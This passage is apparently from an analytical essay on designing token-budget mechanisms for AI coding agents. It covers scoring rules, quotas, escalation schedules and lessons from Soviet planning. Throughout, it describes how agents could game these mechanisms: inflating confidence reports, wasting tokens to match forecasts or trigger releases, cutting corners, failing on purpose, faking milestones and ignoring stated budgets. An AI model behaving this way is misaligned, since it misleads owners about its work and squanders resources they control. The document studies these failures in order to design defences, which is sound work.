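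The inflated figures also made the results worse. Zhou and colleagues replayed the queries with a program that always chose the answer with the highest reward. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of documents, honest confidence gave 0.453, while selecting answers with a Brier score gave 0.328.

### Cancelling the value of selection

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to restore a forecaster's incentive to be honest when the forecaster has a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor asks for a rain forecast to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or at a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can subtract from the forecaster's pay whatever the chosen venue is worth to the forecaster. This deduction cancels the forecaster's stake, so the forecaster's net gain depends only on the forecast's score.

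In the earlier example, the agent would be charged 10 points if selected. Inflating its forecast from 0.55 to 0.60 would then gain it 10 points, but the charge would cancel that gain and its score would fall by 0.25. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for a forecaster with a stake in the decision has this form, a proper score minus the value of the decision to the forecaster.

Zhou and colleagues tested this rule with the payoff tool switched on. The average distance between final and original confidence fell from 0.325 under the plain Brier score to 0.007, and crossings fell from 75.3% to 2.1%. For 92.5% of queries, up from none, the platform chose the same two agents in the same order as it would have using the original confidence.

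This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tool showed the model a list of possible answers with their expected payoffs. The list included the original confidence, and the compensation gave that entry the highest payoff, so the models had to find the highest number in the list and decide to use it. The researchers did not test compensation on models without the tool, so it is unclear whether a model that only reads the rule would see that honesty gives the highest expected payoff.

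They also propose a version called audited pivot scoring. Like the VCG mechanism, it credits a selected agent with the verified value of its result and charges it for the loss it causes the agents it displaces. To save effort, the platform checks only a random share of outcomes. If it checks 30%, it divides each checked reward by 0.3 to keep the average the same. With the tool, crossings fell to 0.8%, but the platform made the same choice as under the original confidence for only 85.5% of queries. The extra charge helps most when agents miscalculate. When the researchers added small random errors to the payoffs in their simulated replay, 11.2% of reports changed the selection under the audited version, compared with 18.6% under compensation alone.

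Both versions depend on assumptions that are easier to meet in a document search than in a budget channel.

| Assumption | In the experiment | For budget requests |
|---|---|---|
| The owner knows what selection is worth to the agent | The rules set it at one point | The owner has to infer it from the agent's behaviour |
| The owner can check outcomes for unselected agents too | Their documents already existed | A refused task has no outcome unless the owner funds it anyway |
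| The agent can't change the outcome after its forecast | The documents were fixed | The agent still has the work to do |
| Only the current score matters | The rules covered one query at a time | The score may affect later grants |
| The agent cares about the average payoff, not the risk | The tool listed averages | Many models avoid risk |

The experiment concerned confidence in documents, so applying its results to budgets is an inference. A stated chance of finishing within a grant is similar to what the models reported. A requested number of tokens is less similar, because it can be misleadingly high or low and the agent partly controls how many it uses.

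An error in the assumed value of selection matters a great deal near a cutoff. In the simulated replay, a 5% error reduced the share of queries with the correct selection from 100% to about 15% under compensation alone, and to 46.5% under the audited version. According to Boutilier, however, if the owner knows each of the agent's stakes to within a range of *δ*, a lie can gain the agent at most 2*δ*. The incentive to lie is strongest near the points where the owner's decision changes, and there the owner loses little by choosing wrongly, for example by funding a task with a 0.58 chance of completion instead of one with a 0.60 chance.

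Refused tasks have no outcomes to check, so the owner has to fund some of them at random to learn whether its refusals were right. This takes a lot of compute, since 100 standard tasks use 16 million tokens on average. Checking fewer outcomes makes each score erratic. When the platform in the web-search experiment checked a tenth of outcomes, the variance of rewards was 15 times as high as with full checking, and in more than half of the rounds it checked nobody. An agent that learns from its rewards would need many more tasks to learn that honest forecasts earn higher rewards.

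Compensation also gives agents a reason to avoid the channel. An agent that expects a generous grant anyway can keep the full benefit by not submitting a forecast. Boutilier proposes paying forecasters enough that they never lose by taking part. A cheaper option for a budget owner is to give no extra tokens to an agent that submits no forecast.

### Making a forecast come true

An agent influences its own token use, so it can improve its score by adjusting that use to match its forecast instead of forecasting better. Suppose it forecasts 200,000 tokens and finishes after 120,000. If the owner grades only accuracy, the agent can waste another 80,000 tokens and get a perfect score. Under Weitzman's charge, wasting them would lose the agent a refund of 40,000 points.

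The charge is less effective against an agent that saves tokens by doing worse work. Weitzman considers a factory that can avoid a shortfall through extra effort. A manager who would rather make the effort than pay the penalty *γ* will meet the target. This helped Soviet planners, since other factories could rely on the promised output. A coding agent close to its forecast might instead skip tests or patch a symptom. Suppose that cutting corners loses the agent 1.5 points for each token it saves, compared with 3 for an overrun. In the formula, 1.5 then replaces *γ*, and the agent's best request falls to the median. It asks for 100,000 tokens on every standard task and cuts corners on the 40% of tasks that need more. The record would show no overruns and no slack. Only a separate check on the quality of the work, such as tests the agent has not seen, would detect the cut corners.

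An agent can also raise its Brier score by failing on purpose. If it has a 0.6 chance of finishing a task, an honest forecast scores 0.76 on average. If it forecasts failure and then gives up, it scores 1. When a finished task is worth 100 points to the agent, it gains by doing this if the score's weight exceeds 250. An owner who sets a very heavy weight to overcome the threshold problem could therefore give the agent a reason to fail. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies scoring rules for forecasters who can affect the outcome in this way.

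Even an agent that works normally can influence the result if its forecast affects its grant. Suppose more confident agents get more tokens, so that an agent stating a probability of *p* has a 0.3 + 0.5*p* chance of finishing. The honest forecast is 0.6, because stating 0.6 makes the chance 0.6, and its expected Brier score is 0.76. But if the agent states a probability of 1, its chance of finishing rises to 0.8 and its expected score to 0.80. The false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable.

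Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under any strictly proper rule. In their simulations with a quadratic score, the best-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no forecasts, they show how to design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the owner likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. No rule can do this for forecasts over three or more outcomes, so asking whether 200,000 tokens will be enough is safer than asking for probabilities of all three amounts in the standard example. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that ordinary proper rules can reward manipulation, and describes a simple class of yes-or-no rules that avoids this.

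How a developer trains the agent also affects whether its forecasts are honest. Oesterheld and colleagues find that forecasts settle at or near honest values if each round of training treats the outcomes produced by the last round's forecasts as fixed, so the agent gets no credit for influencing them. A developer could get a similar effect by training forecasts on recorded runs, whose token use can no longer change. In deployment, an owner could set the grants for a random sample of tasks without looking at the forecasts, and score only the forecasts for those tasks. The agent then can't improve its score by influencing the grant, though it may still want a larger grant for its own sake.

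### Scores that tighten the next budget

An owner who collects forecasts and token records will want to use them to set future budgets. Soviet planners similarly used past output to set factories' targets, and factories learned that a good year led to a harder target. Weitzman calls this the *ratchet principle*. It gives factories reason to hold back output and agents reason to use more tokens than they need.

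We can calculate the effect using Weitzman's prices. Suppose each task comes with a free allowance, so that the agent is charged *β* only for the tokens it requests beyond it. Because the allowance is fixed, it does not change the best request. Now suppose the owner lowers the next allowance by 60 tokens for every 100 left unused. An agent that returns 100 tokens gets back 50 points but loses 60 more on the next task. If it cares about both tasks equally, it does better to waste the tokens. Returning them is worthwhile only if the owner keeps the reduction below 50 tokens for every 100 left unused.

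The Soviet reform reduced this problem by fixing each year's targets and prices at the start of a five-year plan. Factories still expected good results to count against them, but only in the next plan. Weitzman notes that the instructions vaguely allowed planners to reassign targets in extraordinary circumstances, and that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses across factories. Managers who expect such changes have reason to hold back even during the plan.

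An owner of agents could likewise fix allowances and prices for the next 1,000 tasks, but these go out of date. If a new version of the model needs half as many tokens, the owner must either honour allowances twice as large as necessary or break the commitment.

The ratchet should matter less for an agent that starts each task afresh and gives no weight to later ones. Basing allowances on the average use of many different agents also weakens it, because when one agent uses less, most of the resulting cut in allowances falls on the others. Averaging doesn't help if the agents are copies of one model and a developer trains them on their combined results, because training would then favour whatever raises the total, including wasting tokens now to keep every copy's allowance high.

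## Limits on the number of requests

With a quota, the owner doesn't have to judge an agent's arguments or grade its forecasts. The owner can limit how many requests the agent makes, how many tokens it receives in total, or how many requests of each size it makes across a batch of tasks. Limiting total tokens or the number of requests of each size discourages padding, because a padded request leaves the agent with less for its other tasks. Limiting only the number of requests can lead the agent to ask for more each time.

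### Why a count limit leads to bundling

Suppose an agent has used 100,000 tokens on the standard task without finishing. It needs another 100,000 with probability 0.75 and another 300,000 with probability 0.25. If it may make only one request, it must ask for 300,000 to be sure of finishing. If it may make two, it can ask for 100,000 first and come back for 200,000 only if the task turns out to need them. Its average grant is then

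100,000 + 0.25 × 200,000 = 150,000 tokens.

This is half as much as the single request, and the agent is just as certain to finish. The larger request is honest, but the agent will leave 200,000 tokens unused in three cases out of four, and an adjudicator may well blame the agent for slack that the owner's limit caused.

If each request takes 10,000 tokens to prepare, an agent allowed a second request uses an average of 2,500 more tokens on requests but ties up 150,000 fewer. The benefit is much smaller if unused tokens return to a common pool.

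A count limit protects the adjudicator's time and stops an agent from resubmitting a refused request until somebody approves it. To prevent resubmissions, though, the owner only needs to limit repeated requests for the same work, so an agent that has done more work and has new test results could still ask again. The owner can also avoid bundling by releasing increases in fixed steps.

### A quota on sizes

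*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposes a quota on what people may report across many similar decisions. In the standard example, the agent labels each of ten tasks small, medium or large, and the owner grants 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 tokens according to the label, without checking it. The quota requires the labels to match the known frequencies of the task sizes, so the agent must label exactly six tasks small, three medium and one large.

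Suppose the ten tasks have these needs. If the agent labels a small task large, it gains 300,000 tokens it doesn't need, but it has to give the task that needs 400,000 tokens a smaller label, and that task fails. Any false set of labels only rearranges the same ten grants, and the true labels already put each grant where it is needed.

*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) shows that a size quota produces the intended decisions as the number of tasks grows if and only if no rearrangement of the grants would make the agent better off in total than the honest one. Economists call this condition *cyclical monotonicity*. Jackson and Sonnenschein had proved their result under a stricter condition. They credit Townsend with a 1982 forerunner, in which limiting how often an insured person may claim a low income brings the outcome close to efficient.

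The argument holds only if there are many independent tasks, so that actual needs come close to the expected frequencies, and the owner knows those frequencies. The agent must also care about all the tasks. If a separate session handles each task and cares only about that one, each session will claim the large label. To prevent this, the owner can have one session inspect all ten tasks and submit the labels together.

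That session must be able to tell which tasks are large, but current models forecast their token use poorly. The table shows how much this ability matters. In each row, the owner provides 1.6 million tokens, which is what ten independent standard tasks need on average, and the agent tries to finish as many tasks as it can.

| Division of the tokens | Average number of tasks unfinished, out of ten |
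|---|---|
| 160,000 for each task | 4.0 |
| Size quota, agent labels at random | 2.7 |
| Size quota, agent knows every need | 0.76 |
| Limit on the total only, agent knows every need | 0.48 |

A limit on the total works best here because it is more flexible. If two tasks need 400,000 tokens each and the other eight need 100,000 each, the total is exactly 1.6 million, so the agent can finish them all. The size quota gives the agent only one large label, so one of the two large tasks fails.

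The size quota is safer if the agent divides tokens badly or favours some tasks over others. With only a total limit, an agent can use a million tokens on one hopeless bug, whereas the size quota stops it at 400,000. The owner can also see from the labels in advance which tasks are likely to run long.

### How often the labels will be wrong

Even if the owner knows the frequencies, a batch of ten tasks will match them exactly only about 11% of the time. In 35% of batches, no task needs 400,000 tokens, so the agent has to apply the large label to a smaller task. In 26%, at least two tasks need that many, so at least one of them gets too little. On average, at least 1.5 of the ten labels must be false.

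The agent may also give more false labels than the quota requires. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correct the original paper on this point with a three-decision example. In terms of tokens, suppose the agent must use the labels small, medium and large once each, but has two small tasks and one medium task. It could label one small task large and label the other two tasks truthfully. But if it thinks spare tokens would be more useful on the medium task, it will label that task large and one of the small tasks medium, so two labels are false instead of one.

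With three sizes, such chains can at most double the unavoidable number of false labels, to an average of 3.0 in ten. The main theorem still holds after the correction because the share of false labels shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

Ball and Kattwinkel calculate how quickly this happens. For *K* independent tasks and *n* sizes, the average share of wrong decisions is at most

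(*n* − 1)^1.5 / (2√*K*).

With three sizes, the limit on the share of wrong labels is 45% for ten tasks, 10% for 200 and 4.5% for 1,000. These limits apply to any set of frequencies. In the standard example, the share is lower, between about 3.5% and 7% for 200 tasks. Many of those errors give a task too many tokens, so the share of tasks that fail is smaller than the share of wrong labels.

The formula is a reason to use few sizes, because going from three to five nearly triples the limit, and the owner would need eight times as many tasks to bring it back down. Some error remains with any finite number of tasks. *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* proves that, in voting, linking a finite number of decisions can never achieve full efficiency.

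### When the owner gets the frequencies wrong

Adding tasks doesn't help if the quota is wrong. Suppose the owner expects 10% of tasks to be large and 60% to be small, but in fact 20% are large and 50% are small. In every 100 tasks, 20 need a large grant but the quota allows only ten, so ten fail. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, the long-run share of wrong decisions is at most *n* − 1 times the error in the frequencies. Here the error is ten percentage points, so at most 20% of decisions are wrong. If the error were one point, at most 2% would be wrong. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no other rule that relies only on the agent's reports, without payments, can guarantee a smaller share of wrong decisions.

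Two apparent remedies fail because the agent can exploit them. If the owner allows anything from 10% to 20% of labels to be large, the agent can claim 20% every time. If the owner first asks for labels on a trial batch and sets the quota from those, the agent can exaggerate in the trial.

Weitzman's charge avoids this problem because the owner can set it without knowing how common large tasks are. But the charge works only on agents that respond to it, whereas a quota limits what any agent can get.

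Owners of AI agents also have token records, which these quota models leave out. An owner can estimate the frequencies from other agents' runs on similar tasks, and false labels from the current agent can't change that estimate.

### Tasks that are hard together

When a slow test suite makes a whole batch of tasks expensive, the owner no longer has reason to expect one large task in ten. In the extreme case, all ten tasks have the same need: all small with probability 0.6, all medium with probability 0.3 and all large with probability 0.1. If they are all large, the size quota lets only one finish. If they are all medium, it lets four finish. The average number of failures is

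0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7.

This equals the figure for random labels because the agent has no easy task to take tokens from. In a batch of 1,000 such tasks, 27% would still fail on average. Limiting the total to 1.6 million tokens works better, with 1.2 failures in ten, because the agent can finish four large tasks or eight medium ones.

An owner could reduce these failures by checking whether the whole batch is unusually hard before setting its quota. One check, such as timing the test suite, would cover all ten tasks. The agent's own claim that the batch is hard would be poor evidence, because relying on it would restore the incentive to exaggerate that the quota removed.

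### Pooling quotas and splitting tasks

Several agents could share one quota. If ten agents, each with ten tasks, pool their labels, chance differences between batches partly cancel out, and the unavoidable share of false labels falls from about 15% to about 5%.

The drawback of a shared quota is that each agent bears only part of the loss when it exaggerates. Suppose a false large label gains an agent 10 points but causes an average loss of 40 points because some other task gets too little budget. An agent with its own quota loses 30 points overall. In a pool of ten similar agents, about nine-tenths of the loss falls on the others, so the agent loses 4 points and gains 10. If the pool is first come, first served, agents also have reason to claim the large labels before anyone else does.

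Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that agents who coordinate their false reports gain almost nothing when there are many decisions. But their scheme requires each agent to meet its own quota, so the result doesn't cover agents that draw on a common stock of labels. Conflict over a common stock would be weaker among copies of one model if a developer trained them on their combined results, because the training would then count the loss to all the copies.

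A quota that grows with the number of tasks also rewards an agent for splitting its work. If the agent turns one standard task into ten subtasks and receives labels for each, it can claim 1.6 million tokens for a job that needs 160,000 on average. Splitting also gets around a limit on the number of requests, because each subtask comes with its own allowance. The owner has to decide what counts as a task, for instance one ticket in the bug tracker. Requests from helper agents should count against the ticket those agents are working on. An agent with a good reason to split its work can still divide the ticket's grant among the parts.

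### Saving requests for later

In practice, tasks often arrive one at a time, and an agent must decide whether to use a large label now or save it for later. Suppose the agent is starting the first of ten standard tasks and doesn't yet know how hard it is. Labelling the task large instead of medium raises the chance of finishing it from 90% to 100%. But there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine tasks will need 400,000 tokens. If the agent expects to recognise such a task when it comes, it should save the label.

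Saving the label is sensible in this case, but it makes the labels less informative. On the last task, the agent has no reason to save and will use whatever label remains. Ball and Kattwinkel show that saving can also cause lasting errors. In their example, the agent cares which decision it gets on only one type of task, so it reports the other types falsely to keep its preferred labels for later. With three types, at least a third of decisions are wrong however patient the agent is. If honest labelling is strictly better for the agent than any rearrangement, the errors vanish as the agent becomes more patient, but this can happen arbitrarily slowly.

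Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, work out the best rule for a simple version of this problem. In each round, a planner can supply one unit of a good at a fixed cost. The agent always wants the unit, but the unit is worth more than it costs only when the agent's need is high. The planner can't charge for units and never learns how high the need was.

The best rule gives the agent a stock of units that it may take "no questions asked". Each unit it takes reduces the stock by one. The planner also adjusts the stock when the agent declines a unit, but does not always increase it. At first, the agent takes a unit exactly when its need is high. Eventually, it becomes entitled either to a unit in every round or to no more units at all, after which its needs no longer affect what it gets.

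An owner of AI agents who copied this rule would eventually have to refuse justified extensions to an agent after a run of hard tasks. Refilling the stock each month would prevent that, but an agent that expects a refill has less reason to save. Guo and Hörner also find that the arrangement becomes less efficient when needs persist from one round to the next. An agent that works on the same difficult repository for weeks has persistent needs of this kind.

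Guo and Hörner's model leaves out any later evidence of whether a request was needed. An owner who can see how many tokens a task used should be able to do better, for example by returning part of the stock when the records show that an extension was necessary. Simpler rules can be wasteful. Guo and Hörner cite earlier numerical work on two people who exchange favours, in which counting every favour equally, whatever the history, lost up to 30% of the possible benefit.

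### How well models divide a shared budget

A limit on the total leaves the agent to decide which tasks get the tokens. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this well. They gave each model sets of six problems in mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for the whole set. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, and the model wasn't told which were which. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. It limited output tokens in runs that allowed only written reasoning, and actions in runs where the model had tools.

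The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times at each. From these results they calculated the best division of the same total budget and how many problems that division should solve. Across six models, the calculated division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. When the models had no tools, the average difference was 1.16 problems out of six.

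The calculated division has an unfair advantage because it uses success rates that no model knows in advance. It also favours budget levels that did well, sometimes by luck, in a sample of only five runs. An equal split is a fairer comparison because it needs no such knowledge. The results section lists four models, including Claude Opus 4.8, that would have done better with an equal split at the looser budget without tools, although the abstract gives the number as three. Even this comparison favours the equal split, because a problem counted as solved if any recorded success fitted within a sixth of the budget. At the tight budget, an equal split was useless for GPT-5.5, which would have had six tokens for each abstract reasoning problem.

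Even a single model's performance varied widely between types of problem. With tools and a tight budget, GPT-5.5 solved 1.92 programming problems per set against a calculated 2.00, but only 1.80 abstract reasoning problems against 4.92. A model's score on a broad index of capabilities did not predict how well it divided its budget, though six models are too few to rule out a link.

Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budget levels, even though the researchers had shuffled the problems. At the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, while an equal share would have been 16.7%. An agent that behaved this way under a size quota might well give its only large label to whichever task came first.

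At the tight budget, when models with tools missed a problem that the calculated division would have funded, the most common reason was usually that they had used the budget on other problems. This explained 59% of such misses for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for Tencent's Hy-3. At the looser budget, several models more often stopped after making partial progress. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantively changed strategy in response to what they learned during a run, while the other four models did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs.

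The researchers tried to improve the division by requiring an agent to try every problem once before using a second counted action on any of them. The rule helped all three models they tested on programming, where compiling code and running tests quickly show whether an attempt is working. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 problems solved to 4.10. In abstract reasoning, where a brief attempt reveals less, Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48.

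These tests measured skill, and the models had no adjudicator to deceive. But a quota deters exaggeration only if the agent recognises that tokens spent on one task can't be used on another. Before relying on a total limit, an owner can run a batch of past tasks under it and compare the results with those from splitting the same budget equally between tasks. If the agent does worse than the equal split, a cap on each task would at least stop the first task from taking half the budget.

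## Escalation schedules fixed in advance

A cap on each task stops one task from using up a shared budget, but no single cap suits both small and large tasks. An escalation schedule starts with a small grant and raises it in steps that the owner sets before work begins.

The owner sets the total allowed at each step, the condition that releases the next step, and a final stop. For a coding task, the total might start at 100,000 tokens and rise to 200,000 and then 400,000, each time the agent uses it up without finishing. Once the agent has used 400,000 tokens, it stops for good.

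Software applies the schedule without reading a justification, so the agent gains nothing by arguing. The agent never names an amount, so it has no request to pad. The owner also doesn't have to pay for an adjudicator. This is a logical argument, and it fails if the agent can influence the release condition or if someone can override the schedule. The agent may also argue about which schedule applies. If complex tasks get a more generous schedule than routine ones, the owner should assign each task to a schedule before the agent sees it.

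### How much a doubling schedule over-grants

Suppose a task needs 130,000 tokens. The agent uses up the first 100,000, its total budget rises to 200,000, and it finishes with 70,000 left. The total granted is about 1.5 times what the task needed.

The worst case is a task that only just misses a step. One that needs 200,001 tokens gets 400,000, almost twice its need. If the agent keeps its progress and ends with a total grant of *G*, it must have needed more than *G*/2, because otherwise it would have finished at the previous step. For a need of *N*, therefore,

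*G* < 2*N*.

This bound applies only beyond the first step. A task that needs 10,000 tokens still gets 100,000.

If each attempt starts again from nothing, the grants add up. The task that needs 130,000 tokens gets 100,000 for a failed attempt and 200,000 for a new one, or 2.3 times its need in total. With a first grant of *B* and *k* doublings, the total is

*B* + 2*B* + … + 2*ᵏB* = (2*ᵏ*⁺¹ − 1)*B* < 4*N*,

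because *N* must be more than 2*ᵏ*⁻¹*B*. A task that needs 200,001 tokens gets 700,000, or 3.5 times its need.

Doubling is the best growth factor when each attempt starts from scratch. If each step is *r* times the last, the bound is *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for a factor of either 1.5 or 3. When progress carries over, the bound is *r*, so smaller steps waste less. Steps of 25% keep the grant below 1.25 times the need, but they take seven increases to get from 100,000 to 400,000, where doubling takes two.

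In the standard example, the needs happen to match the steps exactly, so there is no slack if progress carries over. If each attempt starts again, average use is

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.3 × 300,000 + 0.1 × 700,000 = 220,000 tokens.

An agent granted 400,000 tokens at the start uses 160,000 on average. So when unused tokens return to a common pool, an escalation schedule that discards progress uses more tokens than the large grant it replaces.

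### Restarting on purpose

Computer scientists sometimes deliberately discard progress, because a search that involves chance can get stuck where a fresh attempt would succeed quickly. The fourfold bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes every attempt needs the same number of tokens.

Suppose that each attempt has an even chance of finishing at 100,000 tokens and otherwise never finishes. Seven attempts of 100,000 tokens all fail 0.8% of the time, while three attempts of 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens have the same maximum total but all fail 12.5% of the time. Without a final stop, the doubling schedule's average token use is infinite, because each further attempt is half as likely to be needed but twice as long. *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* (2009) cites a general result of this kind, that steadily multiplying the length of attempts can be worse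 than the best fixed length by an arbitrarily large factor.

The *Luby strategy* mixes many short attempts with occasional long ones. Their lengths, in units of the first grant, begin 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. Its average total running time stays within a logarithmic factor of that of the best possible restart rule, even if nobody knows how long attempts take. But it can do worse than never restarting, as *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) notes. *Grammatical Evolution with Restarts for Fast Fractal Generation* (2008) reports that the sequence grew "too slowly" in several problems where a few attempts take extremely long. These results assume that each attempt starts from scratch, whereas an agent can keep its files.

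Replays by Srinivasan and colleagues showed that restarting a coding agent from scratch usually loses more than it gains. In their main collection, with a total limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing every run solved 46.2% of issues. Stopping the less promising half of the runs at 20,000 tokens and starting again solved 41.5%, partly because each new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left.

Carrying over the code without the conversation works better. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, a monitor stopped runs that looked likely to fail, and the new attempt could inspect, apply or ignore the old edits. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of issues solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits raised it to 66.8%. Keeping the edits also limited the harm from false alarms. Among stopped runs that would have succeeded, 8.8% ended in failure with the edits available and 27.5% without them.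 But restarts with the edits used 43.8% more tokens than ordinary single runs, while empty restarts used 18.2% more.

The timing of a restart also matters. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that restarting at the best point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while always restarting at step 10 lowered it by 0.07. The researchers identified the best point from measurements of the runs, which an owner who fixes a schedule in advance doesn't have.

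### Dropping weak attempts early

An owner can also run several attempts side by side and stop funding the weakest. Under *successive halving*, all attempts share the first round of funding equally, the worse half drops out, and the rest share the next round. With 2.4 million tokens and eight attempts, each attempt first gets 100,000 tokens. The best four then get 200,000 more each, and the best two get another 400,000 each. Those two end up with 700,000 tokens each, compared with 300,000 under an equal split.

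In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) used the method to choose settings for training machine-learning models. It typically reached about the same accuracy as the baseline methods in a tenth of the time. They also recommended doubling the budget when the necessary amount is unknown, because reusing progress keeps the total within twice that amount.

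Successive halving works well only if early rankings resemble final ones. Otherwise, it may drop the best candidate too soon, according to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024). Attempts at the same coding issue do not meet this condition. The predictions that Srinivasan and colleagues found to be no better than chance at 20,000 tokens improved only slightly later. In their main collection, the chance of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one was 54% at 40,000 tokens and 56% at 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. Halving eight attempts at 20,000 tokens would therefore be close to choosing four at random.

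Shi and Assunção found that differences between issues are much easier to predict than differences between attempts at the same issue, so an owner with records of earlier attempts would do better to move tokens between issues than between attempts.

Jamieson and Talwalkar also assume that scores don't depend on how the algorithm behaves. That is reasonable for a training run, but if an agent knows that its score at 100,000 tokens determines its funding, it can make the easy, visible fixes first and leave the difficult part until later.

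### What releases the next step

With a schedule, the agent no longer has a request to manipulate, but it may be able to manipulate the release condition.

| Release condition | What the agent can manipulate | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It has used up its current total | Its token use, by burning what is left | Hopeless runs get every step |
| A test passes | The test, or code written only to satisfy it | Runs whose progress comes late stop too soon |
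| It has finished a milestone | The appearance of progress | The owner pays for work the task doesn't need |
| An outside estimate of success is high enough | The signs of progress that the estimator measures | Promising runs at difficult tasks stop too soon |

When tokens are released by use, an agent that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to cheat, because it gets the next release whenever the task needs it. But an agent with another use for tokens has a reason to waste the last 50,000 of its 200,000 tokens, since that releases another 200,000. Honest failures are likely to waste more tokens than cheating, since *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents typically kept working after an error from which they could no longer recover.

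A test stops some of these runs if the agent can't edit it. But in Srinivasan and colleagues' main collection, only 32.8% of runs still active at 20,000 tokens had edited any code, although 87.5% had already run tests. If the owner required a newly passing test at that point, about two-thirds of the runs would stop before editing any code. Stopping at the first error would also be a mistake, because 71% of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process* hit at least one. The agent's reaction was more informative. While recovery was still possible, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one sign of an error, compared with 37% of failed runs. But if responding to errors released more tokens, agents could learn to imitate that response.

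When the rule uses an outside estimate, the owner must decide how many runs that would have succeeded it may stop. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a rule that starts from a target, such as letting 95% of successful runs continue. The rule sets its thresholds using past successes and then tests them on other runs. If the test doesn't confirm that the thresholds meet the target, the rule stops no runs.

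To be 95% confident that a threshold lets at least 95% of successful runs through, an owner needs to test it on 59 past successes and find that it stops none of them. The 95% target should apply to the whole schedule, because two checks that each let 95% through will together let through only about 90%. If some agents learn to look promising, the rule saves fewer tokens, but honest runs are no worse off unless the owner tightens the thresholds in response.

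The agent's own forecast is a poor condition for releasing more budget. Lin and colleagues saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs by stopping whenever a model called its task impossible, though this lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But an agent that benefits from continuing can avoid calling its task impossible.

### Milestones and work done for show

In *staged finance*, an investor releases money in rounds as a company reaches agreed milestones. The company then has reason to work on whatever counts as a milestone, even if that work adds little to the product. Evidence of the same problem also comes from Soviet industry, where approval raised a product's price instead of releasing money.

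A Soviet factory could claim a higher official price when it improved a product. Planners judged the improvement from the factory's reported costs and its own justification. According to *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006), factories therefore kept modifying their products whether or not the changes helped buyers, and economists called the useless changes "simulated" innovation. Making and justifying these changes took time away from production, but they still benefited the factory up to a point, because a higher price let it meet its target with less real output.

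Harrison and Kim estimate the effect by comparing official Soviet growth figures for 1951 to 1987 with the CIA's estimates of real growth. The gap was 5.6 percentage points a year in machinery, where the official figure was twice the CIA's, and 0.1 points in fuels. The CIA's method has critics, but the difference between the two industries fits the explanation, since a factory can alter a machine in many ways that a planner can't assess and has far fewer ways to do this with a tonne of coal.

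Some milestones for agents are hard to assess. An agent can write a convincing design document without having solved anything. If writing the document uses 15,000 tokens and completing it releases 200,000, the agent gains 185,000. An honest agent has to write the document too, even if its task doesn't need one. A better milestone is a result that the finished task requires anyway, such as a particular function passing tests on an untouched copy of the code. The agent may still aim for that milestone only to get tokens, but the work will be useful.

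### Why an announced stop may not be believed

The economist János Kornai described firms in socialist economies as having a *soft budget constraint*. These firms expected the state to cover their losses, so they paid little attention to profit. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows how even a lender that cares only about its own returns can end up rescuing a borrower.

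To put their argument in tokens, suppose a finished task is worth 150,000 tokens. A quick plan would need 100,000 and a slow one 200,000, so the owner would never knowingly approve the slow plan. But once the agent has used 100,000 tokens on the slow plan, another 100,000 will produce a result worth 150,000. The owner is then right to follow the approval rule given earlier, which ignores tokens already used, and let the agent continue. An agent that foresees this can choose the slow plan and count on getting the extra tokens, whatever final stop the owner has announced.

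In the model, a bank can't initially tell quick projects from slow ones. Entrepreneurs with slow projects would not apply if they expected the bank to cancel them halfway. The bank would like to promise to cancel slow projects, but both sides would later agree to break that promise.

Dividing the money between two lenders can make the threat credible. The first lender can make a project more valuable by monitoring it. If the first lender can't afford the second stage, a second lender has to pay for it and receives a share of the return. The first lender then has less to gain from monitoring and does less of it, so finishing the project is worth less. In the token example, if the value of finishing fell from 150,000 to 90,000, nobody would spend another 100,000 on it, so slow projects would never start.

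The same discipline also deters slow projects that are worth their full cost. In an extended version of the model, an economy can end up with either small banks and quick, modest projects or large banks and slow, lucrative ones. Dewatripont and Maskin show that the second outcome can be better for everyone, even though large banks also fund some poor projects.

Unlike these entrepreneurs, an AI agent usually works on tasks its owner assigns, so a credible stop can't discourage it from taking on a bad one. The stop can only influence which plan the agent chooses or what a user submits. Ramp's coding agents ignored their stated budget, and an agent that similarly ignores the final stop will choose the slow plan anyway. Refusing the rescue then only loses the 50,000 tokens of value it would have added.

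Even when software enforces the stop, anyone who can edit the setting can still approve more tokens. The owner can make the commitment to stop firmer by giving control of any further tokens to someone with a separate budget.

### A costly, recorded exception

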